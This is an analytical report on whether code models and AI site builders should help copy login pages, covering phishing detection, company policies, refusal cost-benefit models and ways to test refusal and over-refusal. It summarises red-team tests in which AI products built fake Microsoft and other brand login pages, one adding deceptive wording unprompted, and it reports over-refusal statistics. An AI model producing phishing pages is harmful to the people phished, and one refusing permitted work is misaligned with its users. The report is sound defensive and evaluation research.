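Many AI-built pages sit on the hosting company's own domain, as in the cases on Vercel, Lovable and Hugging Face. These domains are old, popular and trusted, and thousands of legitimate sites share them, so a filter can't block them outright or rely on domain age to flag the pages.

Free hosting platforms cause the most trouble for detectors that study web addresses and certificates. Some of these detectors look for signs of phishing in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. On free hosting platforms, one certificate often covers many customers' sites, so a new phishing page may not create a new log entry.

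In *Phishing in the Noise*, Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026) compared phishing and harmless sites on and off free hosting platforms and found that many apparent signs of phishing were signs of free hosting. The number of parts in front of the main domain name was the feature most strongly linked to free hosting, with an association of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature most strongly linked to phishing, how long the certificate was valid, reached only 0.31. A detector trained on ordinary websites could therefore flag harmless sites on free hosting while learning little about how to tell them from phishing sites there. Nowak and colleagues also tried two existing certificate-based detectors on sites from these platforms and found them hard to apply without changes.

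Reference-based detectors are better at catching phishing pages on reputable hosts, because they check whether the address belongs to the brand. A PayPal login page on Vercel's domain is at the wrong address, even though Vercel is reputable. PhishLLM still needs an exception for such pages. Companies such as Citigroup own several domains, so PhishLLM normally avoids false alarms by clearing any page whose domain Google has indexed, which would clear every page on a popular host. Liu and colleagues therefore skip this check for a list of hosting services that includes GitHub, Vercel and Netlify. Someone has to add each new site builder to the list, which brings back a little of the upkeep that PhishLLM was meant to remove.

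The method also produces false alarms specific to shared hosting. If a designer puts a draft of a bank's new login page on Vercel for the bank to review, the page has the bank's logo and a password box at an address that isn't the bank's. A reference-based detector can't distinguish that draft from a phishing page.

The hosting company can more easily tell the two apart. It can check new sites as they go up, before any victim arrives, and phishing may be far more common among new free sites than among the pages people visit. If one new site in 100 were phishing, the detector whose alerts were right 8% of the time in the earlier example would be right 90% of the time. A host can also see who opened the account and what else they have published. An AI site builder has the request that produced the page, which can reveal the phisher's intent, as it did in the DeepSite cases.

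## Whether code models should refuse to copy login pages

A company that hosts websites can look at a finished page and its address, but the maker of a code model often has only the request, perhaps a screenshot of a login page and a line asking for the code. Refusing hinders a phisher only if he can't easily get the page some other way. Refusing an honest developer wastes time without preventing any phishing.

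### Five kinds of request

These requests run from the least to the most likely to come from a phisher:

1. A generic login form with two boxes, a button and no company's name. Almost every web application needs one.
2. A login page for the user's own brand, such as a new design for an existing site.
3. Another company's login page for its looks only. A student might rebuild Spotify's as an exercise, with nothing behind the button.
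4. Another company's login page that also records the passwords people type.
5. Any login page, if the user says that the purpose is to trick people.

Honest people make all five kinds of request. An agency redesigning a bank's site or moving it to new software works from pictures of the bank's login page, and the new page has to accept passwords. Employers who train staff against phishing send them fake emails, and the linked pages may imitate well-known brands and record who fills them in. The trainer may say outright that the page should fool employees. Researchers who build or test phishing detectors also need realistic fakes, and Ji and colleagues generated more than 28,000 for their study.

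Unlike phishers, these people have permission, but a model can't verify the contract between an agency and a bank, and anyone can claim to have one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

All three companies forbid phishing as a purpose. None of them bans copying a login page as such.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, comes closest to a ban on copying login pages. It prohibits content for phishing, "including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages". The policy gives these sites as an example of phishing, so it doesn't clearly cover a student who copies a login page as an exercise.

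OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit fraud, scams and impersonation but do not mention phishing. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, OpenAI's guidance for the version of ChatGPT that acts on websites for the user, mentions phishing and also forbids impersonating an organisation "without consent or legal right". This is the most useful wording of the three because it makes the rule depend on permission.

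Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates phishing. Its impersonation rule covers only individuals, so a fake company page falls under the bans on phishing and fraud. Google added the explicit mention of phishing in a rewording that, according to its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, did not change the rules or their enforcement.

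All three companies also forbid infringing intellectual property, so a copied logo may break their rules even if the page deceives nobody. This is probably the bigger risk when someone copies a page only for its looks.

The exceptions are poorly suited to security training. Anthropic's section on computer systems allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation, but its section on fraud, which contains the phishing ban, has no equivalent exemption. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, and OpenAI grants them to particular partners case by case. OpenAI also bans unsolicited safety testing, so a team repeating PhishGen's tests on its models today would probably need permission.

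OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security workers fewer refusals. OpenAI does so because defenders and attackers use the same techniques, according to its *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* concedes that safeguards may get in the way of legitimate security work. OpenAI still blocks credential theft for vetted users. It has released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer risky requests, only to members of a vetted programme, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

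Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, including Defense Access and Red Team Access. Defense Access covers work such as building detectors, and an individual with a photo ID can apply and expect an answer in about two days. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and imitation of real attackers. Only organisations can apply for it, and decisions take two weeks or more. They must also confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic doesn't mention simulated phishing pages, but they seem to belong in Red Team Access. An employer who sends one test email a year is unlikely to go through that process, and a training company whose customers prompt the model themselves can't get approval yet.

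Companies also enforce their rules by closing accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million accounts banned between July and December 2025 for violations of all kinds, but gives no figure for phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. An account's history can clarify a request that is ambiguous on its own. For example, someone who asks for the login pages of twelve banks in an afternoon is probably not doing legitimate design work.

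### Judging the answer instead of the user

A ban on phishing doesn't settle how a model should answer an ambiguous request. OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how brittle this was. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same details.

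They trained later models, including GPT-5, to judge the answer instead. The model can answer directly, give a limited answer that stays at a harmless level of detail, or refuse and suggest an alternative. During training, graders score each answer for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is:

*r = h × s*

An answer counts as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. A fully unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it points the user to something useful. If the user clearly states an intention to harm, the model should refuse to give even information it would otherwise provide.

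OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, comparing two models that differed only in this part of their training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. However, OpenAI was testing its own method, and the categories it used were too broad to show how well the method works on login pages.

A model can explain the chemistry of an explosive in general terms and leave out the quantities, but a login page has no general version. The nearest equivalent is to leave out the copied company's branding or the code that records passwords. GPT-5 may have done both in PhishGen, where most of its pages were generic. Of its 1,682 pages, 347 (21%) sent visitors to another address without saving what they had typed, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. Ji and colleagues think this redirecting may suppress the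 harmful part of the page, but they don't claim to know its cause.

Whether a model lowers the barrier to phishing also depends on what the user could get elsewhere. Copying PayPal's login page for someone lowers it very little when a ready-made copy costs $10.

### When a refusal does more good than harm

A simple rule can weigh these considerations. A model should refuse when:

*p × u × H > (1 − p) × B*

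Here *p* is the chance that the request is malicious, *u* is the share of the harm that a refusal would prevent, *H* is the harm the page would otherwise do, and *B* is the loss to an honest user from a refusal. The left side is the expected harm prevented, and the right side is the expected loss to honest users.

Suppose one request in 200 is malicious, a malicious page does $2,000 of harm (ten victims losing $200 each), and a refusal prevents 5% of that harm. Refusing then prevents an average of 50 cents of harm per request. It makes sense only if it costs an honest user less than about 50 cents, which is half a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

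The table holds *u* and *H* fixed and varies only the chance of malice. Those chances are made up, because nobody has published real ones.

| Request | Chance of malice | Refuse if an honest user would lose less than |
|---|---|---|
| Generic login form | 0.1% | 10 cents |
| User's own brand | 0.5% | 50 cents |
| Another company's page, looks only | 2% | $2 |
| Another company's page that records passwords | 30% | $43 |
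| Stated intent to deceive | 95% | $1,900 |

A developer who has to write a generic form by hand loses far more than 10 cents, so the model should write it. At the other end of the scale, almost no honest user would lose $1,900 from a refusal, and a security trainer with a real need can apply for vetted access. The hard case is a page that carries another company's brand and records passwords, because a refusal would cost a student less than $43 but might cost an agency with a deadline more.

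Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists similar factors, including likelihood, scale and how much the technology contributes. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe and warns against refusing reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms. Yet it tells Claude not to help with biological weapons even when the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher. The rule also supports refusing in that case, because a harm of billions of dollars outweighs the honest user's loss even at a one-in-a-million chance of malice. The harm from a fake login page is far too small to justify refusal at those odds.

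Most disagreements about refusals are about how much they prevent. People who think refusals are pointless say that phishing kits already exist, and for famous brands they are largely right. A refusal could prevent more when the target is a small credit union that no kit covers.

Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* adds that a subscription to a phishing service leaves a payment trail for the police to follow, unlike a free account with a site builder. A refusal that sends a phisher back to the kit market could therefore make him easier to catch, although he may find a free kit that leaves no payment trail either.

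Open-weight models are the other substitute. The models in PhishGen that didn't refuse made poor copies, but stronger open models have come out since. OpenAI has also seen more malicious users who work with several companies' models. One company's refusals therefore prevent little. If all the large companies refused, *u* might rise from 5% to 20%, which would raise the 50-cent threshold to about $2. Honest users would then have fewer alternatives, so *B* would rise too. Open-weight models limit how far *u* can rise, because nobody can force refusals on people who run their own copies.

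The best argument for refusing despite these substitutes is that small obstacles put beginners off. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harms that take skilled adaptation of a model from harms that anyone can do with a public one, such as the sexualised images of real people that users made in early 2026 with Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. They also found signs on criminal forums that safeguards limit the growth of new harms. But beginners on those forums already preferred ready-made scripts to AI, so a beginner who meets a refusal may go back to a kit.

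Refusals probably stop mostly the less harmful phishers. In Oest and colleagues' data, a tenth of the attacks drew 89% of the traceable visits. Suppose harm is proportional to visits and refusals stop 5% of attacks, all outside that top tenth. The average harm per attack is still $2,000, but the smaller attacks average about $240. Refusals then prevent about $12 of harm per malicious request instead of $100, and the threshold for a request with a 0.5% chance of malice falls from 50 cents to 6 cents.

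### Refusing every copy of another company's login page

The simplest policy is for a model to refuse to copy any login page that doesn't belong to the user. Supporters can argue that few honest people need such a copy, that a model can't check whether the user has permission, and that a flat rule is harder for users to get around than a judgement about their motives.

The numbers above give some support for refusing to copy login pages that record passwords. They give much less support for refusing when only the page's appearance is copied, because refusal is then worthwhile only if it costs an honest user less than $2, and two minutes of a developer's time is worth that much.

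The policy also depends on the model identifying whose page it is copying. It will recognise PayPal's page but perhaps not a small credit union's, and a user can claim to own an obscure brand. A flat rule therefore works best for famous brands, but refusals are least useful there because phishing kits already include copies of those brands' pages.

Uneven refusals, like those in PhishGen, can also move attacks to other targets. Suppose a model refuses to copy a well-protected brand's login page for 100 phishers. Five give up, and ten switch to a smaller company whose customers lose 50% more per attack. The extra harm from those ten cancels out the harm avoided when the five gave up. Netcraft already sees phishers moving towards human resources software and benefits portals, which employees trust but the public may not know. AI site builders may be one cause of this shift, but nobody has shown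 that refusals are.

A flat rule against copying login pages would also block honest web agencies. In PhishGen, the ten models that accept images refused about 12% of requests that included the real page's code, the highest rate for any type of input. An agency moving a client's site to new software would naturally include that code.

Proof of ownership could fix part of this. Web hosts already ask customers to show that they control a domain by adding a DNS record to it. A model maker or site builder could ask for the same before copying a branded login page, and an agency could get the record from its client. This would delay honest users by a few minutes, but simply claiming to own a page would no longer be enough. Students and researchers still couldn't qualify.

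### Refusing only on signs of deception

A model could instead copy login pages by default and refuse when something suggests fraud. This follows the companies' own rules, which depend on the user's purpose, and it doesn't affect most honest users because they rarely show signs of fraud. Some of the phishers who used DeepSite showed such signs in their requests to the builder.

The obvious objection is that a careful phisher has no reason to state his purpose. A policy like this catches careless people, who may well be the beginners that refusals can still deter, but it doesn't stop professionals. It can also penalise honesty by refusing a security trainer who mentions a phishing exercise while giving the code to a criminal who asks only for a login page.

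Models also interpret these signs inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which used harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task, found that models changed their behaviour after minor rewording. Some didn't identify when a request called for limits, and others did but didn't keep to them. Average scores hid this inconsistency, because a model could look safe overall while treating near-identical requests differently.

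Recognising the risk of phishing doesn't always stop a model from producing the page. Netcraft found live phishing pages that still contained text from the AI that wrote them, sometimes including its warnings about the risks of phishing.

A coding agent working on a whole project has more evidence than a chatbot given one screenshot, because it can often see the address the page will use and where the form sends its contents. A page with a bank's name, an address unconnected to the bank and a script that forwards passwords to a private messaging account is strong evidence of phishing, whatever the user says. An honest agency's project would not have this combination. For a company that sells only a model, refusing on such evidence and closing accounts with a suspicious history seems a better policy than a flat ban on copying login pages.

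### Building the form without the brand

A model could also write the login form but leave out the other company's name, logo and distinctive design, which is close to a safe completion. This gives an honest user working code to which he can add his own branding, without giving a phisher the parts that impersonate the company.

The decision rule can compare offering an unbranded form with refusing. Suppose a request to copy another company's page and record passwords has a 30% chance of being malicious. If a refusal costs an honest agency $40 and prevents 5% of the harm, its expected net gain over complying is $30 in prevented harm minus $28 in costs to honest agencies, or $2. If an unbranded form costs the agency only $10 and prevents 3% of the harm, the net gain is $18 − $7 = $11.

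Those figures assume that removing the brand hinders phishers. If it prevents only 1% of the harm, the policy does slightly worse than complying ($6 − $7 = −$1). Such a small effect is quite possible, since adding a company's logo to a finished page takes a few minutes and little skill. The phishers whom Kaspersky found on EdgeOne Pages used no logo and relied on the email to persuade victims.

Logo-based detectors also have more trouble catching unbranded pages, as happened with GPT-5's pages in PhishGen. Adding the real logo makes a page easier to catch, but a phisher who relies on a persuasive email can leave the logo out.

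If a model leaves out the branding, it should say so. Anthropic's list of ways Claude can be overcautious includes giving a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. A developer who doesn't know the omission was deliberate may spend an hour trying to correct it.

### Acting where pages are published

The last position is that models should write whatever login pages people ask for, and hosting companies should deal with the fakes. A copied page harms nobody until it goes online at an address that doesn't belong to the brand, and the host can see that address. Checks by hosts also catch pages made with phishing kits and open-weight models, which a model maker's refusals can't stop.

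The decision rule strongly favours takedowns by hosts, because a host can be much surer than a model maker that a page is used for phishing. In the earlier example of a host checking new free sites, 90% of its alarms were right, so *p* is 0.9 instead of 0.005. In Oest and colleagues' study, 38% of the visits to phishing pages came after security companies had detected them, so removing a page at that point would prevent about 38% of the harm. If the harm is still $2,000, a takedown is worth it unless a wrongly removed site would lose more than $6,840. If phishers put most pages straight back up and *u* falls to 5%, the threshold drops to $900. A small shop's site could lose that much over a busy weekend, so hosts still need a quick way for people to appeal.

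Lovable has described the most detailed controls. Proofpoint's researchers met no safeguards when they built test phishing sites there in mid-2025, and the tool even added deceptive wording of its own. Lovable says that in July 2025 it began checking requests as users typed them and scanning published projects every day. After Proofpoint shared its findings, Lovable took down a group of phishing sites with hundreds of domains within a week. It also planned checks on user accounts for that autumn. Witts (2025), in *Hackers Are Vibe Coding Phishing Websites To Steal Credentials*, quotes a spokesperson who promised not to tolerate malicious content. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of these controls.

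With a daily scan, a page that goes up at a random time is online for an average of 12 hours before it is scanned. That is more than half the length of the average attack that Oest and colleagues observed. Scanning each page as it goes up would remove this delay.

In the documented cases, Vercel and Hugging Face acted after outsiders had found the pages, and Hugging Face took almost two weeks to remove those on its site. A host that relies on reports does not check a page before victims visit it.

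Netcraft tested several other site builders, without naming them, and found that most of them also filter requests inconsistently. Its staff easily made, but never published, working copies of a postal company's and a streaming service's pages. Some builders required only an email address to sign up, so a phisher who loses one account can open another. Monthly reports of abuse on one platform rose from fewer than 250 in January 2025 to more than 4,000 in October. Some of that increase must come from the platform's own growth and from better reporting.

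Netcraft, which sells takedowns, reports that its median takedown time is 33 minutes and argues that defenders have become as fast as phishers. The figure presumably leaves out the time before anyone notices the page. That time was about nine hours in Oest and colleagues' study, so faster removal would help much less than earlier detection.

The main weakness of relying on web hosts to catch phishing pages is that a phisher can take the code to a host that doesn't check. An ordinary host also never sees the request that produced the page, so it lacks the clearest evidence of intent. Some hosts ignore complaints. A site builder that both writes and publishes pages can refuse requests that show signs of deception and also scan the pages it publishes.

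Model makers can influence what site builders do. Anthropic's rules apply to the end users of any product that includes Claude, so its phishing ban already covers anyone using a site builder that runs on Claude. Anthropic could also require these builders to scan the pages they publish. The same company would then be responsible for both the request to create a page and the address where it appears, with almost no burden on honest developers.

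## How to test a refusal policy

Most of the values in the decision rule above were made up, and a model maker could replace them with measurements. The rule weighs the harm that a refusal prevents (*p* × *u* × *H*) against the loss to honest users ((1 − *p*) × *B*). It assumes that a model either refuses every request of a given kind or answers them all. Real models refuse some of each, so a test also has to measure *m*, the share of malicious requests that the model refuses, and *f*, the share of honest requests that it refuses, which is the false-refusal rate. The net benefit per request is then:

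*p × u × H × m − (1 − p) × B × f*

By the earlier figures, a model that refuses every request to copy another company's page and record passwords prevents $30 of harm and costs honest agencies $28 per request, a net benefit of $2. A model that refuses 80% of the malicious requests and 10% of the honest ones stops fewer phishers, but its net benefit is $24 − $2.80 = $21.20 per request.

| Term | How to estimate it | Main weakness |
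|---|---|---|
| *m* and *f* | Send the model matched pairs of requests | Test requests may not resemble real ones |
| *B* | Time developers whose honest request the model refuses | Volunteers have no client waiting |
| *u* | Run an uplift trial and audit a site builder | Small effects are hard to detect |
| *H* | Count victims per page in the impersonated company's records | A few pages do most of the harm |
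| *p* | Have people read a random sample of real requests | Criminals can hide their purpose |

Only the company that holds the request logs can estimate *p*. Its reviewers should read a random sample of requests, because a sample of flagged requests would leave out whatever the filter misses. They could then check how many of the resulting pages later appeared in phishing reports. That count would be a minimum, since some phishing pages go unreported.

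To estimate *B*, researchers could give professional developers a legitimate task, have the model refuse to help a random half of them, and compare how long the two groups take.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two requests that are the same except for one feature. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, with 250 safe questions that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones. A model that refuses both "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" is reacting to the word "kill".

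For login pages, both requests in a pair should have the same screenshot and wording. A pair that tests ownership might have a coding agent work on a project for an invented bank. In one version, the bank owns the web address and the server that receives the form, and in the other, someone else does. The versions differ in their project files, and a phisher would find it harder to disguise those files than to lie about himself.

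Purpose pairs, which change only the reason the user gives, are harder to interpret. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) wrote two requests for identical actions with different openings. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. The researchers recommend judging the technical content of a request and ignoring the stated intent. A model that refuses only when the user admits to a crime will do very well on purpose pairs but stop hardly any careful phishers. A third version that gives no reason would show how the model treats them.

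Testers should also include a version in which the user truthfully says he has permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the rest. The students who mentioned these may have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers reworded their requests to remove the claims, and refusals fell to 13.7%. The percentages imply about 130 such requests, so that is about 11 fewer refusals, and the models date from 2024. But if the effect persists, agencies that explain themselves are refused more often than those that don't.

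### What to count as a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Til Jordan, 2026) compared this method with the verdicts of two other AI models that read each answer, over 7,664 prompts. Phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. It undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because Opus 5 words them conversationally.

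Phrase counts would do even worse on login pages. In a 2025 test described below, the site builder Lovable produced a fake Microsoft login page and then explained why it wouldn't help collect the stolen passwords. A phrase search would count that response as a refusal. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, GPT-5 often wrote a generic form instead of a fake login page without declining anything, which a phrase search would miss.

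It is better to grade the page itself on whether it shows another company's branding and whether it records dummy credentials. The same page can be good service to one user and harmful to another:

| What the model produces | If the user owns the brand | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Branded page that records the dummy login | Full help | Harmful compliance |
| Branded page that records nothing | Partial help | Partial harm |
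| Working form without the brand | Partial help | Less harm, but still usable with a persuasive email |
| No usable page | Refusal or failure | Refusal or failure |

Testers should publish the counts for each row, since a single refusal rate would hide the middle two rows. They also need people to check the recognition software's branding results, because it seems to have missed many logos on the Wells Fargo pages.

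The last row mixes unwillingness with inability. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) had coding agents copy a website from a picture, using requests framed to avoid refusals. No agent openly refused, yet 16 of the 37 models listed never produced a page that the researchers could display. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had a recorded run of about 520 tokens, compared with about 370,000 for Opus 4. Such a short run could be a technical fault or a quiet refusal, and the results don't show which. Adding a legitimate request of the same difficulty would help, because a model that builds a page for the site's owner but not for an impostor has the skill to do the task.

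Jordan's grading rules could be adapted for the written part of an answer. He used two AI judges, both from companies other than the tested model's maker. They labelled each answer as complied, partial, refused or asked for clarification, based on the content delivered rather than on how the model described it. A person also labelled 100 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. When the two judges agreed, the person agreed with them 91% of the time, and most of the errors were answers that the judges had wrongly labelled refusals. A test that relies on AI judges alone may therefore slightly overstate false refusals.

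Testers also have to distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter, which can stop a request before the model replies. On one set of harmless prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Honest users get no answer in either case, so *f* is 23.6%, but retraining the model would change only the 6.2%.

### Stricter, or better at telling requests apart

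A new version of a model that refuses more phishers may just be refusing more of everyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities:

*separation = z(m) − z(f)*

*threshold = −½ × (z(m) + z(f))*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A larger separation means the model is better at telling malicious requests from honest ones, and a lower threshold means it refuses more of both.

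Suppose an old version refuses 70% of malicious requests and 10% of honest ones, and a new version refuses 85% and 22%. The separation is 1.81 for both, while the threshold falls from 0.38 to −0.13, so the new version is stricter but no better at distinguishing malicious requests from honest ones.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of models on cybersecurity requests, uses a simpler score called refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky ones refused, minus 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. In the example, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.63 between the two versions. But it gives both kinds of error equal weight. If one request in 200 is malicious and a refusal costs an honest user $1, the net benefit falls from 25 cents a request to 21 cents, because there are far more honest users.

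Attaching a screenshot can change a model's willingness to comply, regardless of what the image shows. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank white image to requests that didn't mention one. They tested 17 open-weight models, some with reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in all. The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to refusing 74.1%. A test with screenshots therefore needs two comparison groups that use the same words, one with no image and one with a blank image. Otherwise, a tester could attribute to the login page an effect that any image would have had. The researchers ran the models without any provider's filter, so the size of the effect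 in commercial products is unknown.

### Brands, languages and long sessions

An average across brands can hide a policy that protects famous companies and leaves small ones exposed. To check for this, testers should send the same matched pairs of requests for well-known and little-known brands. The brands should be in the same line of business, because models refuse more often for banks than for shops. The owner's request in each pair shows how well the model can copy that brand's page when it doesn't refuse, which solves much of the problem that led Ji and colleagues to leave out regional brands.

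This comparison needs real brands, because models won't recognize an invented brand and testers can't make one famous. Ideally, the brands' owners would agree to take part. A few credit unions might well volunteer, since they would learn how exposed their pages are to copying.

To compare refusals across languages, testers should have native speakers translate the pairs, and should also write several versions of each request in the original language. *OpenSafeIntent* showed that minor rewording can change what a model does. If Portuguese requests get 8% more refusals than English ones, but rewording the English requests changes the rate by 7%, the gap is weak evidence that the model treats Portuguese differently.

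Tests should include long sessions because developers rarely ask for a whole page in one message. Linder and colleagues warn that a harmful task can be spread over several requests that each look minor, so testers should grade the files left at the end of the session as well as each answer. Earlier turns can also affect how models treat honest users. When Jordan asked nine models for opinions about institutions, asking a harmless question first lowered their answer rate by 4 to 35 percentage points. The same kind of opening question made little difference on requests from public tests, so the effect evidently depends on the type of request. Nobody seems to have measured it for login pages.

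### What the existing tests measure

The best-known test of whether AI products will help make fake login pages is *VibeScamming* (2025), by Guardio Labs, the research team of the security company whose price estimates appear above. The testers played a beginner who wanted to send text messages leading to a fake Microsoft login page. They followed a fixed script with ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable, in which the next step depended on whether the product refused. They scored each answer by how useful it would be to the scammer, up to 380 points in total, then converted the total to a scale on which 10 means highly resistant.

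In the opening stage, ChatGPT and Claude each refused at first and then complied, scoring 25 out of 50, while Lovable complied at once and scored 50. ChatGPT was the most resistant in the later stages. For helping with hosting, it scored 4 out of 20, Claude 11 and Lovable 19.

The hosting score is flawed because Lovable hosts every site its users make, honest or not, and would have got most of those points whatever its refusal policy. The scale also rewards incompetence, as when ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button and so was less useful to a scammer. The script contains no honest requests, so a product that refused to build any login page for anybody would get a perfect 10. The test covers only one brand and three products, so it is useful mainly as a demonstration that safeguards were weak in early 2025. Lovable says it has since added checks.

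General tests of false refusal have the opposite gap, because they contain harmless requests but almost nothing about web pages. *XSTest* found in 2023 that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, compared with 6.4% and 2% for GPT-4. XSTest is no longer hard. *OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as an over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists, for example when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It generates its prompts automatically, and its hard set contains 1,319 of them.

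Jordan ran both in August 2026, along with a newer harmless set called FalseReject and a harmful one called StrongREJECT. The figures are the share of prompts that the model itself refused:

| Model | *XSTest* (harmless) | *OR-Bench* hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
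| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Opus 5 looks much more permissive than Haiku 4.5 only when the provider's filter is left out. With the filter, Opus 5 rejects 97.1% of the harmful prompts and 23.6% of the hard harmless ones, close to Haiku's 97.8% and 32.8%. The same model's false-refusal rate can be under 1% or over 15% depending on who chose the prompts, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how often honest users meet a refusal.

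Most of the prompts also ask for written answers. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. How a model responds to questions is therefore weak evidence of how it responds when someone asks for a working page.

Cybersecurity tests come a little closer to what is needed. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) measures how often models refuse harmless requests about security work that may look malicious. Campbell and colleagues used real requests and found that models refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. But their data had no malicious requests, so they couldn't measure whether the strictest model was also the best at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. They also identified refusals by matching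 phrases, which misses some refusals and counts some answers as refusals.

Reviews tend to treat refusals of malicious requests and false refusals of safe ones separately. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) covers 13 collections of malicious coding requests and excludes false refusals. *CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, measures both. It also gives each model a utility score and a threat score, which count how often it succeeds at safe and at risky tasks. A refusal and a failed attempt both count as zero, so these scores measure what users get but not whether the model refused or failed. They also depend on which tasks the testers classify as safe or risky.

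*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether vision-language models refuse too much, but its only task is describing pictures that contain text. Nobody seems to have published a test in which models build login pages from screenshots, with honest requests matched to the malicious ones.

### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a model maker wants to know whether a new policy has raised false refusals from 5% to 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of honest requests needed for each policy is:

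*n = [1.96 × √(2q(1 − q)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²*

Here *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *q* is their average. For rates of 5% and 10%, the first product in the brackets is 0.730 and the second is 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives about 435 requests per policy. The tester would expect about 22 refusals under the old policy and 44 under the new one.

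Testing both policies on the same requests can reduce the number needed. If the new policy refuses everything the old one did and more, about 155 requests are enough. There is no reduction if the two policies' refusals are unrelated.

Smaller differences take far more requests to detect. Telling a 1% refusal rate from a 2% one requires about 2,320 per policy, so *XSTest*, with 250 safe questions, is too small to rank the current models that refuse about 1% of them.

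The requests also have to be truly different. A model that refuses one request about a brand will often refuse the others, so money is better spent on more brands than on more repeats. Fifteen rewordings for each of 29 brands make 435 requests, but if answers about the same brand have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 2.4 times as many, or about 1,040. Jordan's data show the same pattern. With 60 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once narrowed the margin of error on his main result for Opus 5 only from 12.9 percentage points to 8.6. With ten repeats each, going from 10 questions to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

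Testing whether a policy works evenly across brands and languages takes many more requests. Two groups of brands in three languages make six combinations, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in each takes 2,610 requests per policy in total. A company that makes models could still easily afford to run them, but they would add noticeably to the work of the people who check the pages.

### A trial of marginal uplift

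Matched pairs measure what a model does, but not whether it matters. To estimate *u*, researchers also need to see what people can do without the model. Linder and colleagues make the same point about simple requests, where the model's answers may add little to what anyone could find with a search engine.

A trial could recruit people with little programming experience and assign them at random to three groups:

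1. The control group has ordinary web tools, such as a search engine, tutorials, free templates and a website builder without AI.
2. The second group has the same tools and a code model that follows the refusal policy under test.
3. The third group has the same tools and a version of the model that always helps.

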